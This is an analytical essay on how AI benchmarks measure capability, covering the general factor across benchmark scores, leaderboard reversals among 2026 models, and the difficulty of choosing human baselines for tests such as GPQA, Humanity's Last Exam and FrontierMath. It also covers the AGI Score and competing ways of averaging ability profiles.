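Correlations between benchmarks are higher than those between most mental tests. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, using the models' ranks instead of their raw scores. Subject matter made surprisingly little difference. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. (One passage on Epoch's page swaps these two figures, but the surrounding text supports this order.)

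Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to benchmarks from 2023 onwards. The first component captured about half of the variance, and the benchmarks that made up most of it all had positive weights of similar size. The second component was weaker and statistically borderline. It was high for models that were good at working with software tools but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

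The first component's share of one half is close to the usual figure for people, but the resemblance may be partly accidental. If 17 benchmarks all correlated at 0.73, the first component would capture about 75% of the variance, so Epoch evidently used rather different sets of scores in its two analyses. Epoch also filled in missing scores by copying from the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look more orderly than they are.

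Researchers disagree about the number of factors in language models' test scores. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while David Ilić found a single general factor. Ilić and Gilles Gignac then analysed 591 language models on 12 tests and found a general factor plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading. Larger models tended to score higher on both, with diminishing returns.

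According to the blog, the conflict comes partly from the choice of tests. A factor analysis can only find abilities that its tests measure, and psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence. AI systems may need a different set. For example, nobody tests adults on counting the letters in a word, because almost all of them can do it, but language models have differed a good deal on such tasks.

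*General scales unlock AI evaluation*, by Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025), avoids this problem by rating the questions instead of looking for patterns among models. The researchers wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including how much reasoning and how much specialised knowledge it takes. A language model rates every question on each scale, and the researchers then estimate the level of demand at which a system's success rate falls to 50%. They applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks.

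Unlike a factor score, the resulting profile can be interpreted without comparing the system with others. It can also predict success on a new question from that question's ratings, and it can show that a supposed test of reasoning mostly requires knowledge. However, the researchers had to choose which 18 demands to rate, and the profiles omit any ability that none of the scales describes.

### How growth and shared data can produce a common factor

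Benchmark scores correlate highly partly because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Similarly, children's height and vocabulary correlate strongly between the ages of 5 and 15 because both grow with age, which doesn't show that one ability produces both. Psychologists compare children of the same age to avoid this problem.

Progress over time could by itself make two skills correlate strongly. Suppose a model's programming and mathematics skills each consist of a shared trend that grows over time and an independent part. If the trend has three times the variance of each independent part, the two skills correlate at $3/(3+1) = 0.75$, slightly more than Epoch's median, even though the correlation would be zero among models released on the same day.

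The correlation between benchmark scores for models of the same age is probably well above zero, but the range of ages does affect Epoch AI's results. The scores for the length of task that models can complete cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. When benchmarks cover only recent models, their rankings can differ more. Range restriction affects comparisons among leading models in the same way as comparisons among experts.

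Shared training data could have a similar effect. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise from many small, unrelated elements. If there are 100 independent skills and each test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25 skills and correlate at about 0.5, as if one general ability accounted for half of the variance in each. For a language model, the elements might be facts, phrases and methods picked up from text. Training a bigger model on more text gives it more of these elements, and its scores rise on many benchmarks together.

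Epoch gives two possible explanations, "deep" and "contingent", for the main component it found in AI benchmark scores. In the deep case, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want systems that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

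Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch considers the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data stronger evidence. But developers might buy such data even if training in one field helps in others. A direct test would use an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If scores on it followed the main component, that would strongly support the deep explanation. Outsiders cannot tell which tasks are unusual, though, because they do not know what developers have trained their models on.

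*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) describes artificial general intelligence as reflecting the variance shared by AI systems' performances on different tasks, by analogy with the general factor in people. It also requires the tasks to be new to the system, because success on practised tasks shows achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. By that standard, a strong common factor across benchmarks that developers have prepared for could measure only preparation.

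### When the leader on the index trails on a benchmark

Because every slope in the index is positive, a model with a higher index should have a higher expected score on every benchmark. Leading models often break this rule. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch index. But OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that with tools such as web search, the model scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

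| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work on a computer) | 64.6% | 52.6% | 30.0% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 41.4% | 31.4% | 26.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | 63.6% |

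The most striking case is Claude Opus 5, which trails Astra by 24 percentage points on the mathematics and by 35 on the scientific work, but leads it by 6 on Humanity's Last Exam. Small differences in such tables deserve little trust because companies choose what to include and usually run many of the tests themselves, although OpenAI had no motive to exaggerate a rival's lead.

Combining benchmarks differently can also change the models' overall order. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and only 0.3 points ahead of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a newer version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra tied with Fable 5.1 and scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

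An index can predict scores well overall despite reversals like these, because most of the variance in Epoch's data comes from differences between models that are far apart in capability. In the 2025 data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the original scale. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, so the top ten spanned only four or five months of progress. With gaps that small, individual strengths and weaknesses can decide the ranking on a particular benchmark.

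Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a newer model, shows the effect of time more directly. It lists scores for Astra, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on ten benchmarks. Astra and Fable 5.1 came out within days of each other, and Astra leads on seven benchmarks while Fable 5.1 leads on three. Fable 5.2 beats Astra on all ten, with 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic chose the benchmarks, and its choice may favour its new model, but a few months of general progress would also produce a lead on all ten. The ranking is mixed again between Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 is ahead on most of the benchmarks they share but behind on AutomationBench, by 51.4% to 53.9%.

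## Human baselines on question sets that span many fields

A ranking of models does not show how they compare with people, so developers often quote an "expert" score beside a model's. But on a test that spans many fields, no single person is an expert in all of them. A physicist who takes a test of physics, chemistry and biology is a specialist in one of the three fields and an educated outsider in the other two. "Human level" could therefore mean the score of one such person, the score of a team with a specialist in each field, or the share of questions that at least one person can answer.

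### Specialists and outsiders on GPQA

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026), people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in hindsight. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with free use of the web and an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

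Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, a score of 65% means knowing about 53% of the answers, and a score of 34% means knowing 12%. Half an hour with a search engine evidently did little to replace years of study. The gap between the two scores is much wider than the 2.4 percentage points between specialists and other doctors on the Human Diagnosis Project's cases, probably in part because GPQA's questions were meant to be hard for outsiders.

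Now suppose that a test gives equal weight to three fields, and that an expert in one of them is a typical outsider in the other two. The expert's score is

$$\frac{65 + 34 + 34}{3} \approx 44\%$$

A panel of three experts, each answering only the questions from their own field, would score 65%. A model that scored 50% would be about six points above each expert alone and 15 points below the panel. Adding fields widens the gap between a lone expert and the panel. With $n$ fields, a lone expert scores $34 + 31/n$ per cent, or about 37% for ten fields, while a panel with one expert per field still scores 65%.

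The assumption that all outsiders are alike is rough, since a chemist probably knows more physics than a biologist does. Specialists could also score above 65% by pooling their answers. If three specialists in the same field each had a 65% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, at least two would choose the right answer 72% of the time. Real experts share some misconceptions, so they would gain less, but pooling helped the doctors on the Human Diagnosis Project considerably.

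### How the choice of questions affects the gap

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question was included only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the outsiders answered incorrectly. On those original answers, the experts therefore score 100% and the outsiders less than half, whatever the true difference between them.

In an extreme case, this kind of selection can create a large gap between equally good groups. Suppose two experts and three outsiders answer each question in a large set, and each person has a 50% chance of being right. One question in eight will pass the filter by luck. On those questions, the experts score 100% and the outsiders average 25%. New experts and new outsiders would both average 50% on the same questions.

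The results on the full set show that GPQA's experts were better than its non-experts. But we can't estimate from the original answers how well a new panel of experts would do on Diamond. The new panel would still get 65% if all the questions were equally hard for experts, but 100% if every expert could answer the same questions.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra gets 96% on Diamond, or about 190 of the 198 questions. The experts' 65% isn't directly comparable, because it comes from the full set, including the questions that experts got wrong. Comparing Astra with a single expert is safer. Even someone who answered every question in their own field correctly and scored 34% in the other two would average only 56% if the fields had equal weight, well below Astra's score. Astra probably beats a panel of typical specialists too, but confirming this would require new specialists to answer the Diamond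 questions.

### An exam with no human score

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, selected for being hard for models. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote them. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. A short-answer question qualified only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model succeeded. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review.

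The exam therefore began as a set of questions that some expert could answer and the models of late 2024 mostly could not. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 8.0%, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each. A person who guessed on those and left the rest blank could score almost 5%, but beating GPT-4o this way would not show that the person knew more. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, cite the exam as an example of selection that biases comparisons between models and people.

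Phan and colleagues write of a gap between models and human experts. They base the expert side of the comparison on who wrote the questions, not on the scores of a group of people who took the exam. Together, the contributors should score close to 100%, because one of them supplied the answer to each question. But each contributor wrote only two or three questions on average, and one who could answer only those would score about 0.1%.

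A specialist in a large subject could score much higher than that. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, note that mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. A mathematician who answered every mathematics question correctly and guessed on the other multiple-choice questions would score at most about 46%. No real mathematician would come close, since the questions come from many branches of mathematics. The best model's score was 38.3% when Riemer and Peter wrote in January 2026. The later scores of 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 74.2% for Fable 5.2, both with tools, are higher than a specialist in any one subject could plausibly reach. There is no measured panel score to compare them with.

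Possible errors in the official answers also make very high scores harder to interpret. In an audit of the published questions, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the answers. The rate was about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, and would have been 25% there if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count an answer as disputed. If every disputed answer were wrong, an expert who answered every question correctly would score about 85%.

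However, reviewers may disagree even when the answer is correct. Phan and colleagues describe several cases in which one reviewer knew of something essential, such as a decades-old paper, that the others did not. Even experts in the right subject can lack the knowledge that a particular question requires.

### One team or all the teams together

Epoch AI ran one of the few contests designed to provide a human baseline for a very hard benchmark, FrontierMath. Its problems range from undergraduate level to ones that challenge Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about 40 exceptional undergraduates and subject experts took part at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI.

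| How Epoch AI counted the results | Share of the 23 problems |
|---|---|
| Average of the eight teams | 19% |
| Range for most teams | 13% to 26% |
| At least one team correct | about 35% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini, one attempt at each problem | 22% |

The model solved five problems, slightly more than the average team, which solved between four and five. All the teams together solved eight. Whether the model was above or below human level therefore depends on whether we average the teams' results or pool them.

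Both ways of combining the teams' results are flawed. Sixteen of the problems came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and no team had experts in all four. The average therefore understates what such a team could do, much as 44% understates what three scientists could do on GPQA.

The pooled score has the opposite fault, because it gives people eight attempts at a problem and the model only one. If each team had an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of the eight would solve it would be 57%. Adding more teams would keep raising the pooled score even if nobody got better at mathematics. Pooling also requires someone who can tell which team is right. Epoch AI could, because it had the answers, but eight teams with different answers would first have to work out which one was correct. On GPQA, by contrast, a panel could choose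 its physicist for a physics question without seeing the answer.

Epoch AI estimated human performance in the contest at about 20% to 30%, between the teams' average and the pooled score. It then tried to estimate a baseline for the full benchmark, where 40% of the problems are research-level, compared with 70% in the contest. Reweighting the contest results to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulty levels raised the teams' average to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, when its actual score on the full benchmark was 19%. If the adjustment inflates human scores by the same proportion, the corrected range is roughly 15% to 27%.

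Epoch AI nonetheless considered 30% to 50% the most informative baseline for the full benchmark, though it had doubts about the adjustment. The full benchmark would probably also be harder for the participants because Epoch AI had chosen contest problems to suit their knowledge. But more time might have helped the teams considerably. Survey respondents had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

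The contest used only FrontierMath problems from Tiers 1 to 3, so none of these figures is a baseline for GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4.

### Programmers working on someone else's code

People with experience in the right field can still lack the knowledge a task requires. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at the AI testing organisation METR, compared two groups of programmers on real problems in one of METR's software projects. The groups were the project's maintainers, who looked after its code, and skilled contractors who had not worked on it. Maintainers then graded the solutions from 0 to 1, where 1 meant ready to use and 0.25 meant small changes were needed first.

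| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a step that fails when drawing a graph | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Second half of a two-part problem (contractor had a slightly different version) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

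The contractors took about ten times as long in total, and two of their four solutions were worse. Four comparisons from one project are too few to estimate the ratio reliably, but the gap is too large to dismiss. It also shows how narrow specialised knowledge can be, since both groups were programmers and differed in how well they knew one project and its tools.

The contractors often did not know a tool or technique that the project used. The AI models Kwa and colleagues tested on the same project (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) knew the tools but struggled to take account of the wider code. They failed to write the comments properly in about 30 attempts, although this was among the easiest tasks for a maintainer. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but much less often than the maintainers' times would.

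This matters because METR measures AI progress by how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If maintainers were 5.5 to 18.6 times as fast as those skilled people on all the tasks, the same performance would give a horizon of only 6 to 20 minutes. The true difference is probably smaller, because METR designed most of its test tasks to need little background knowledge.

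Measured by the same method as the models, the contractors who provided most of the longer timings had a horizon of only about an hour and a half, slightly shorter than o3's, even though they were paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task. For the same reason, the researchers used only successful attempts to time the tasks, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

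Outsiders were also less reliable graders. When Kwa and colleagues had several people grade the same solutions, the maintainers' grades correlated at about 0.9 and the contractors' at 0.5 to 0.6. A benchmark without a fixed answer key may therefore need specialists to judge the answers, even if its human baseline comes from non-specialists.

### What it means to beat a panel

A model that beats a panel of specialists across many fields has a kind of breadth that no person has. On GPQA, expertise in biology is of little help with the physics questions, but one model can do well in biology, physics and chemistry. This breadth is also useful in practice, because someone with a question that crosses fields can put it to one system instead of finding a specialist in each.

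A panel's average score reflects typical specialists, and the best ones may do much better. A high score on questions with known answers also does not show that a model could do the specialists' jobs, which include deciding which questions to ask. Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score on their own exam would not by itself suggest "autonomous research capabilities".

Riemer and Peter go further, arguing that a bar exam can predict whether a person will be a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job, but that for an AI system the exam measures only performance on the exam. They are right that we cannot assume exam scores predict competence in AI systems just because they do in people. But whether scores predict a model's usefulness at work is an empirical question, and their claim is too strong without evidence that they don't. Mathematicians find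 some use for the models that do well on mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

Benchmarks built from professional work are meant to test the connection more directly. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, consists of 1,346 open-ended tasks from areas such as finance, law, medicine and education, most with a checklist of 15 to 40 points for marking the answer. GPT-5.4, a model older than Astra, scored 84.65% in finance but only 42.84% in science and engineering. These scores resemble a human specialist's profile, though the science and engineering tasks may have been harder or their checklists stricter. Scores from human professionals on the same tasks would help separate these explanations.

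Comparing models with one another avoids this problem. GPT-5.4 dominated finance, while Claude Opus 4.6 excelled in law and the humanities. These rankings show that no single model was the best in everything. They don't support the stronger conclusion in *Xpertbench* that no single model is yet an expert in everything, because a model could trail its rival in law and still outperform most lawyers.

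### Proposals for better baselines

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Both would get the same instructions, examples and tools, and answer in the same format. This is a sensible way to measure abilities that most adults have, and puzzle tests such as ARC-AGI also use ordinary people for comparison. But on specialist questions, the human baseline would be very low. Skilled outsiders with web access got only 34% on GPQA, so a representative group would probably score close to the 25% expected from guessing.

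No one group of people can suit every test, so a clear description of the group matters at least as much as a rule for choosing it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, asks developers who use a human baseline to state:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty
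- any differences between the test that people took and the one the model took
- the reason for summarising human scores differently from the model's, if the developer did so

Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison, such as expert judgement or earlier models' scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared spring 2025 model reports from three leading developers with the standard and found noticeable differences. It suggested that developers could improve fairly easily by copying one another's best practices.

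A single "expert" figure in a table of model scores would fail most of these requirements. Epoch AI's account of its contest does much better, since it explains who took part, what help they could use and why the average and pooled scores differ. The METR comparison suggests that developers should also report how well their human participants knew the particular material in the test, because a list of qualifications might not distinguish the maintainers from the contractors.

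## The AGI Score: ten abilities averaged into one number

A test that covers many professions needs specialists from each of them for its human baseline. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by testing abilities that educated adults have whatever their job, such as retelling a story, keeping a beat or working out the rule behind a pattern. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Its AGI Score runs from 0 to 100%, and a system that reaches 100% counts as AGI.

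The 33 authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence the score is based on.

### Ten points for each ability

That theory, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, classifies human abilities. Psychologists developed it over about a century by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests whose scores correlate. It has the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, such as scanning a crowded picture for a target. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow it, at least implicitly.

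Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each a maximum of ten points, and adapted tests of the narrow abilities for use with AI systems. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, understanding texts, writing, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
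| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, understanding other minds, planning, adapting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things quickly and without making them up | 4 | 4 |
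| Visual processing | Interpreting, producing and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues first reported a score of 58% for GPT-5 because their summary table gave it five points for working memory when the detailed results added up to four.

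Ten of the 30 points that separate the models come from images and sound, which GPT-4 could not handle at all in this assessment. Neither model earned any points for storing long-term memories, since neither keeps learning after its training ends. Both also earned none of the four points available for avoiding invented facts.

The general-knowledge questions show what "well-educated" means here. Hendrycks and colleagues ask what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, but they also ask for the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of the Guardian Council in Iran. Many good lawyers would fail the chemistry question. A score of 100% therefore represents someone highly proficient in everything on the list, not a typical graduate. The published results cover the two models but no people, so it is hard to tell how far below 100% a typical graduate would score.

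Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task and give examples rather than fixing a set of questions, and they invite anyone to grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to train for, but different graders can reach different totals. The marks are also coarse. Planning, for example, is worth a single point, so a system gets either full marks for it or none.

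### How an average can hide a weakness

In an average, a high score in one ability can make up for a low score in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could therefore look general while failing completely at something essential, such as memory.

Suppose that one system scores 0.6 in all ten abilities, and another scores 1.0 in five and 0.2 in the other five. Both average 0.6. To tell them apart, Fourati uses the generalised mean, which has an adjustable exponent $p$:

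$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in ability $i$ and $n$ is the number of abilities. With $p=1$ the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at $p=0$, but its limit there is the geometric mean, the $n$th root of all the scores multiplied together. At $p=-1$ it gives the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score.

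The even system scores 0.6 for any exponent. For the uneven one, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1.0 \times 0.2} \approx 0.45$, the harmonic mean is $2/(1/1.0 + 1/0.2) \approx 0.33$, and the minimum is 0.2.

Fourati thinks that the arithmetic mean is too lenient and that the harmonic mean is too harsh, since it falls almost to zero for any very uneven system. The proposed compromise averages the results over all exponents from -1 to 1:

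$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

AUC stands for the area under the curve that shows how $M_p$ changes with $p$. Fourati recalculated the scores of both models, using the 58% version for GPT-5:

| Rule | Uneven example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p=1$) | 60% | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean ($p=0$) | 45% | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean ($p=-1$) | 33% | 0% | 0% |
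| Average over exponents from -1 to 1 | 45% | 7% | 24% |

### The trouble with zeros

Strictly, GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0%, because the mean multiplies the scores together and GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a tiny constant, $10^{-6}$, which can stand for the smallest competence a test could detect. The published mean of 16% depends on that constant, and would be 39% with a floor of 1%. That floor would be easy to defend, since the lowest nonzero mark a grader can give for memory storage is one point out of ten.

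The average over exponents is less sensitive, but GPT-5's 24% would still become about 22% with a true zero and 36% with a floor of 1%.

Scores under strict rules also depend on how finely the list divides the abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces an earlier list by McGrew that treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If we merge them in the AGI Score, nine abilities remain and GPT-5 gets 20% for long-term memory. Its arithmetic mean rises only from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean rises from exactly zero to 54%. Dividing the abilities further has the opposite effect. When Fourati also applied the geometric mean within each of the ten abilities, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19% because it had scored nothing for adapting to feedback. If the list of narrow skills were long enough, every system and every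 person would score zero on at least one.

Fourati supports the stricter measure by comparing GPT-5's scores with its results on a hard set of abstract puzzles, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. The stricter measure's 24% is closer to those results than the arithmetic mean of 58%. This is weak support, because benchmark scores depend on how hard the questions are. With easier puzzles, the arithmetic mean would have looked like the better match.

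A separate test on 17 ordinary benchmarks shows that the choice of rule can change a ranking. From Fourati's listed scores, GPT-5.1 has an arithmetic mean of 58%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 57%. By the geometric mean, Claude leads by 42% to 40%. The reversal comes from one benchmark on understanding computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Whether that gap should outweigh GPT-5.1's lead elsewhere depends on whether the user needs a system that can operate a computer by looking at the screen. The 17 benchmarks also include a set of very hard mathematics contest problems on which both models scored below 2%. Most well-educated adults would score zero on it, so a strict rule would rate a model as less general for failing at something that hardly any human can do.

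### What the tasks require

Fourati argues for strictness partly because human abilities are correlated. But that correlation does not show that a weakness in one ability blocks the use of another, and ordinary intelligence tests also add up scores from separate parts.

A better way to choose a rule is to ask how many abilities a typical task requires. We can treat each ability score as the chance of doing that part of a task successfully. If every task requires just one ability, picked at random, the arithmetic mean is the share of tasks a system will complete, and the even and uneven systems above both complete 60%. If every task requires two abilities, the chances multiply, so the even system completes 36% of tasks and the uneven one only slightly fewer, at 34%. If every task requires all ten, the even system completes 0.6% and the uneven one only 0.03%. The case for a strict rule is therefore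 strong for long projects that draw on everything a person can do, but weak for the short, separate questions people often ask a chatbot.

Systems can also work around their weaknesses, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model that cannot store memories can reread a long record of earlier work, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds create an illusion of generality that breaks down when a task requires context accumulated over days or weeks. That may be right about long tasks, but people also keep notebooks, and we don't usually consider them less intelligent for it. If workarounds can sometimes make up for a weakness, a rule based only on the weakest ability is too harsh.

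The objection about compensation also doesn't apply at the top of the scale, because AGI is defined as a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every ability. At 95%, no ability can be below half marks. At 90%, though, one ability can be missing altogether. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storing memories, and so would have a kind of amnesia. They warn that the total could mislead for this reason and recommend publishing the separate scores with it. Their figure of 57% gives little idea of how hard the remaining 43 points will be, so it is easy to misread as the distance covered on the way to AGI.

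### Scores for newer models

In August 2026, the website Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for their definition still showed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore the score of a model from August 2025, and newer ones may score considerably higher. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when it runs inside software that lets it use tools to carry out long tasks. Whether that improvement should count depends on the earlier dispute about workarounds.

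In November 2025, co-author Adam Khoja forecast a 50% chance that a model will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, as reported in ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*. According to the article, the researchers thought that only long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough and that ordinary research and engineering would close the other gaps. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which uses the same framework, names visual processing and continual learning as the largest remaining challenges.

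The lack of newer scores became a bigger problem in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to GPT-6 Astra. Much of the dispute that followed was about a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Scores for all ten abilities would have shown whether Astra still has GPT-5's gaps in memory and perception.

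### A profile with no total

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, does without a total. It also lists ten abilities, which it calls faculties. Eight are building blocks:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

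The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

For each faculty, testers would measure the percentage of a large sample of adults that the system outperforms. The result is a capability profile, such as the 90th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning. Percentiles also fix a weakness of the AGI Score, because they compare a system with real people rather than with an imagined person who has mastered everything.

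The DeepMind researchers want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, but they acknowledge that this causes a difficulty. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the result shows how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* is so far a plan for measurement, and its profiles describe hypothetical systems. The researchers consider the existing tests inadequate, with large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they announced the paper, they launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

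### Applying the rules to people

We can check these rules by applying them to a human expert. Suppose a cardiologist takes tests in ten professional fields and scores 1.0 in cardiology, 0.6 in two neighbouring specialties and 0.05 in seven distant fields such as contract law and bridge engineering. These invented scores have an arithmetic mean of 0.26, a geometric mean of 0.11 and a harmonic mean of 0.07. Someone who scored 0.26 in all ten fields would have the same arithmetic mean as the cardiologist but a higher score under every stricter rule. If the cardiologist scored zero in even one field, her geometric mean would be zero. Under a strict rule applied to professional fields, almost no expert would count as general.

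Suppose the same cardiologist takes tests of basic abilities and scores 1.0 on five and 0.7 on the other five. Her arithmetic mean is 0.85, her geometric mean 0.84 and her harmonic mean 0.82. The choice of averaging rule hardly matters because people rarely specialise in working memory or visual processing the way they specialise in medicine, so testing basic abilities avoids most of the problem.

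The geometric mean doesn't avoid the whole problem. A blind lawyer could score zero for visual processing, which would make her geometric mean zero as well, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. A supporter of strict rules could answer that vision isn't essential, but then the result depends on which abilities the testers call essential.

DeepMind's profiles have a similar problem. According to the framework, a system below the human median in even one faculty has significant weaknesses, and one that lags behind humans in any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, the figure is one in 11, so about 91% of people would fail a test meant to show human generality.

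A reasonable defence of that standard is that a system meant to do the work of many different people should match people in general, not one particular person. But "human level" then means a combination of abilities that few humans have.

Another drawback of testing basic abilities is that it leaves out specialised skill, the subject of most research on expertise. A chess player who specialises in the French Defence and one who specialises in the Sicilian could get the same AGI Score, although each plays about a standard deviation worse in the other's opening. The score doesn't show which fields a system knows. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and write that they are not measuring specialised know-how or predicting which jobs AI could do.

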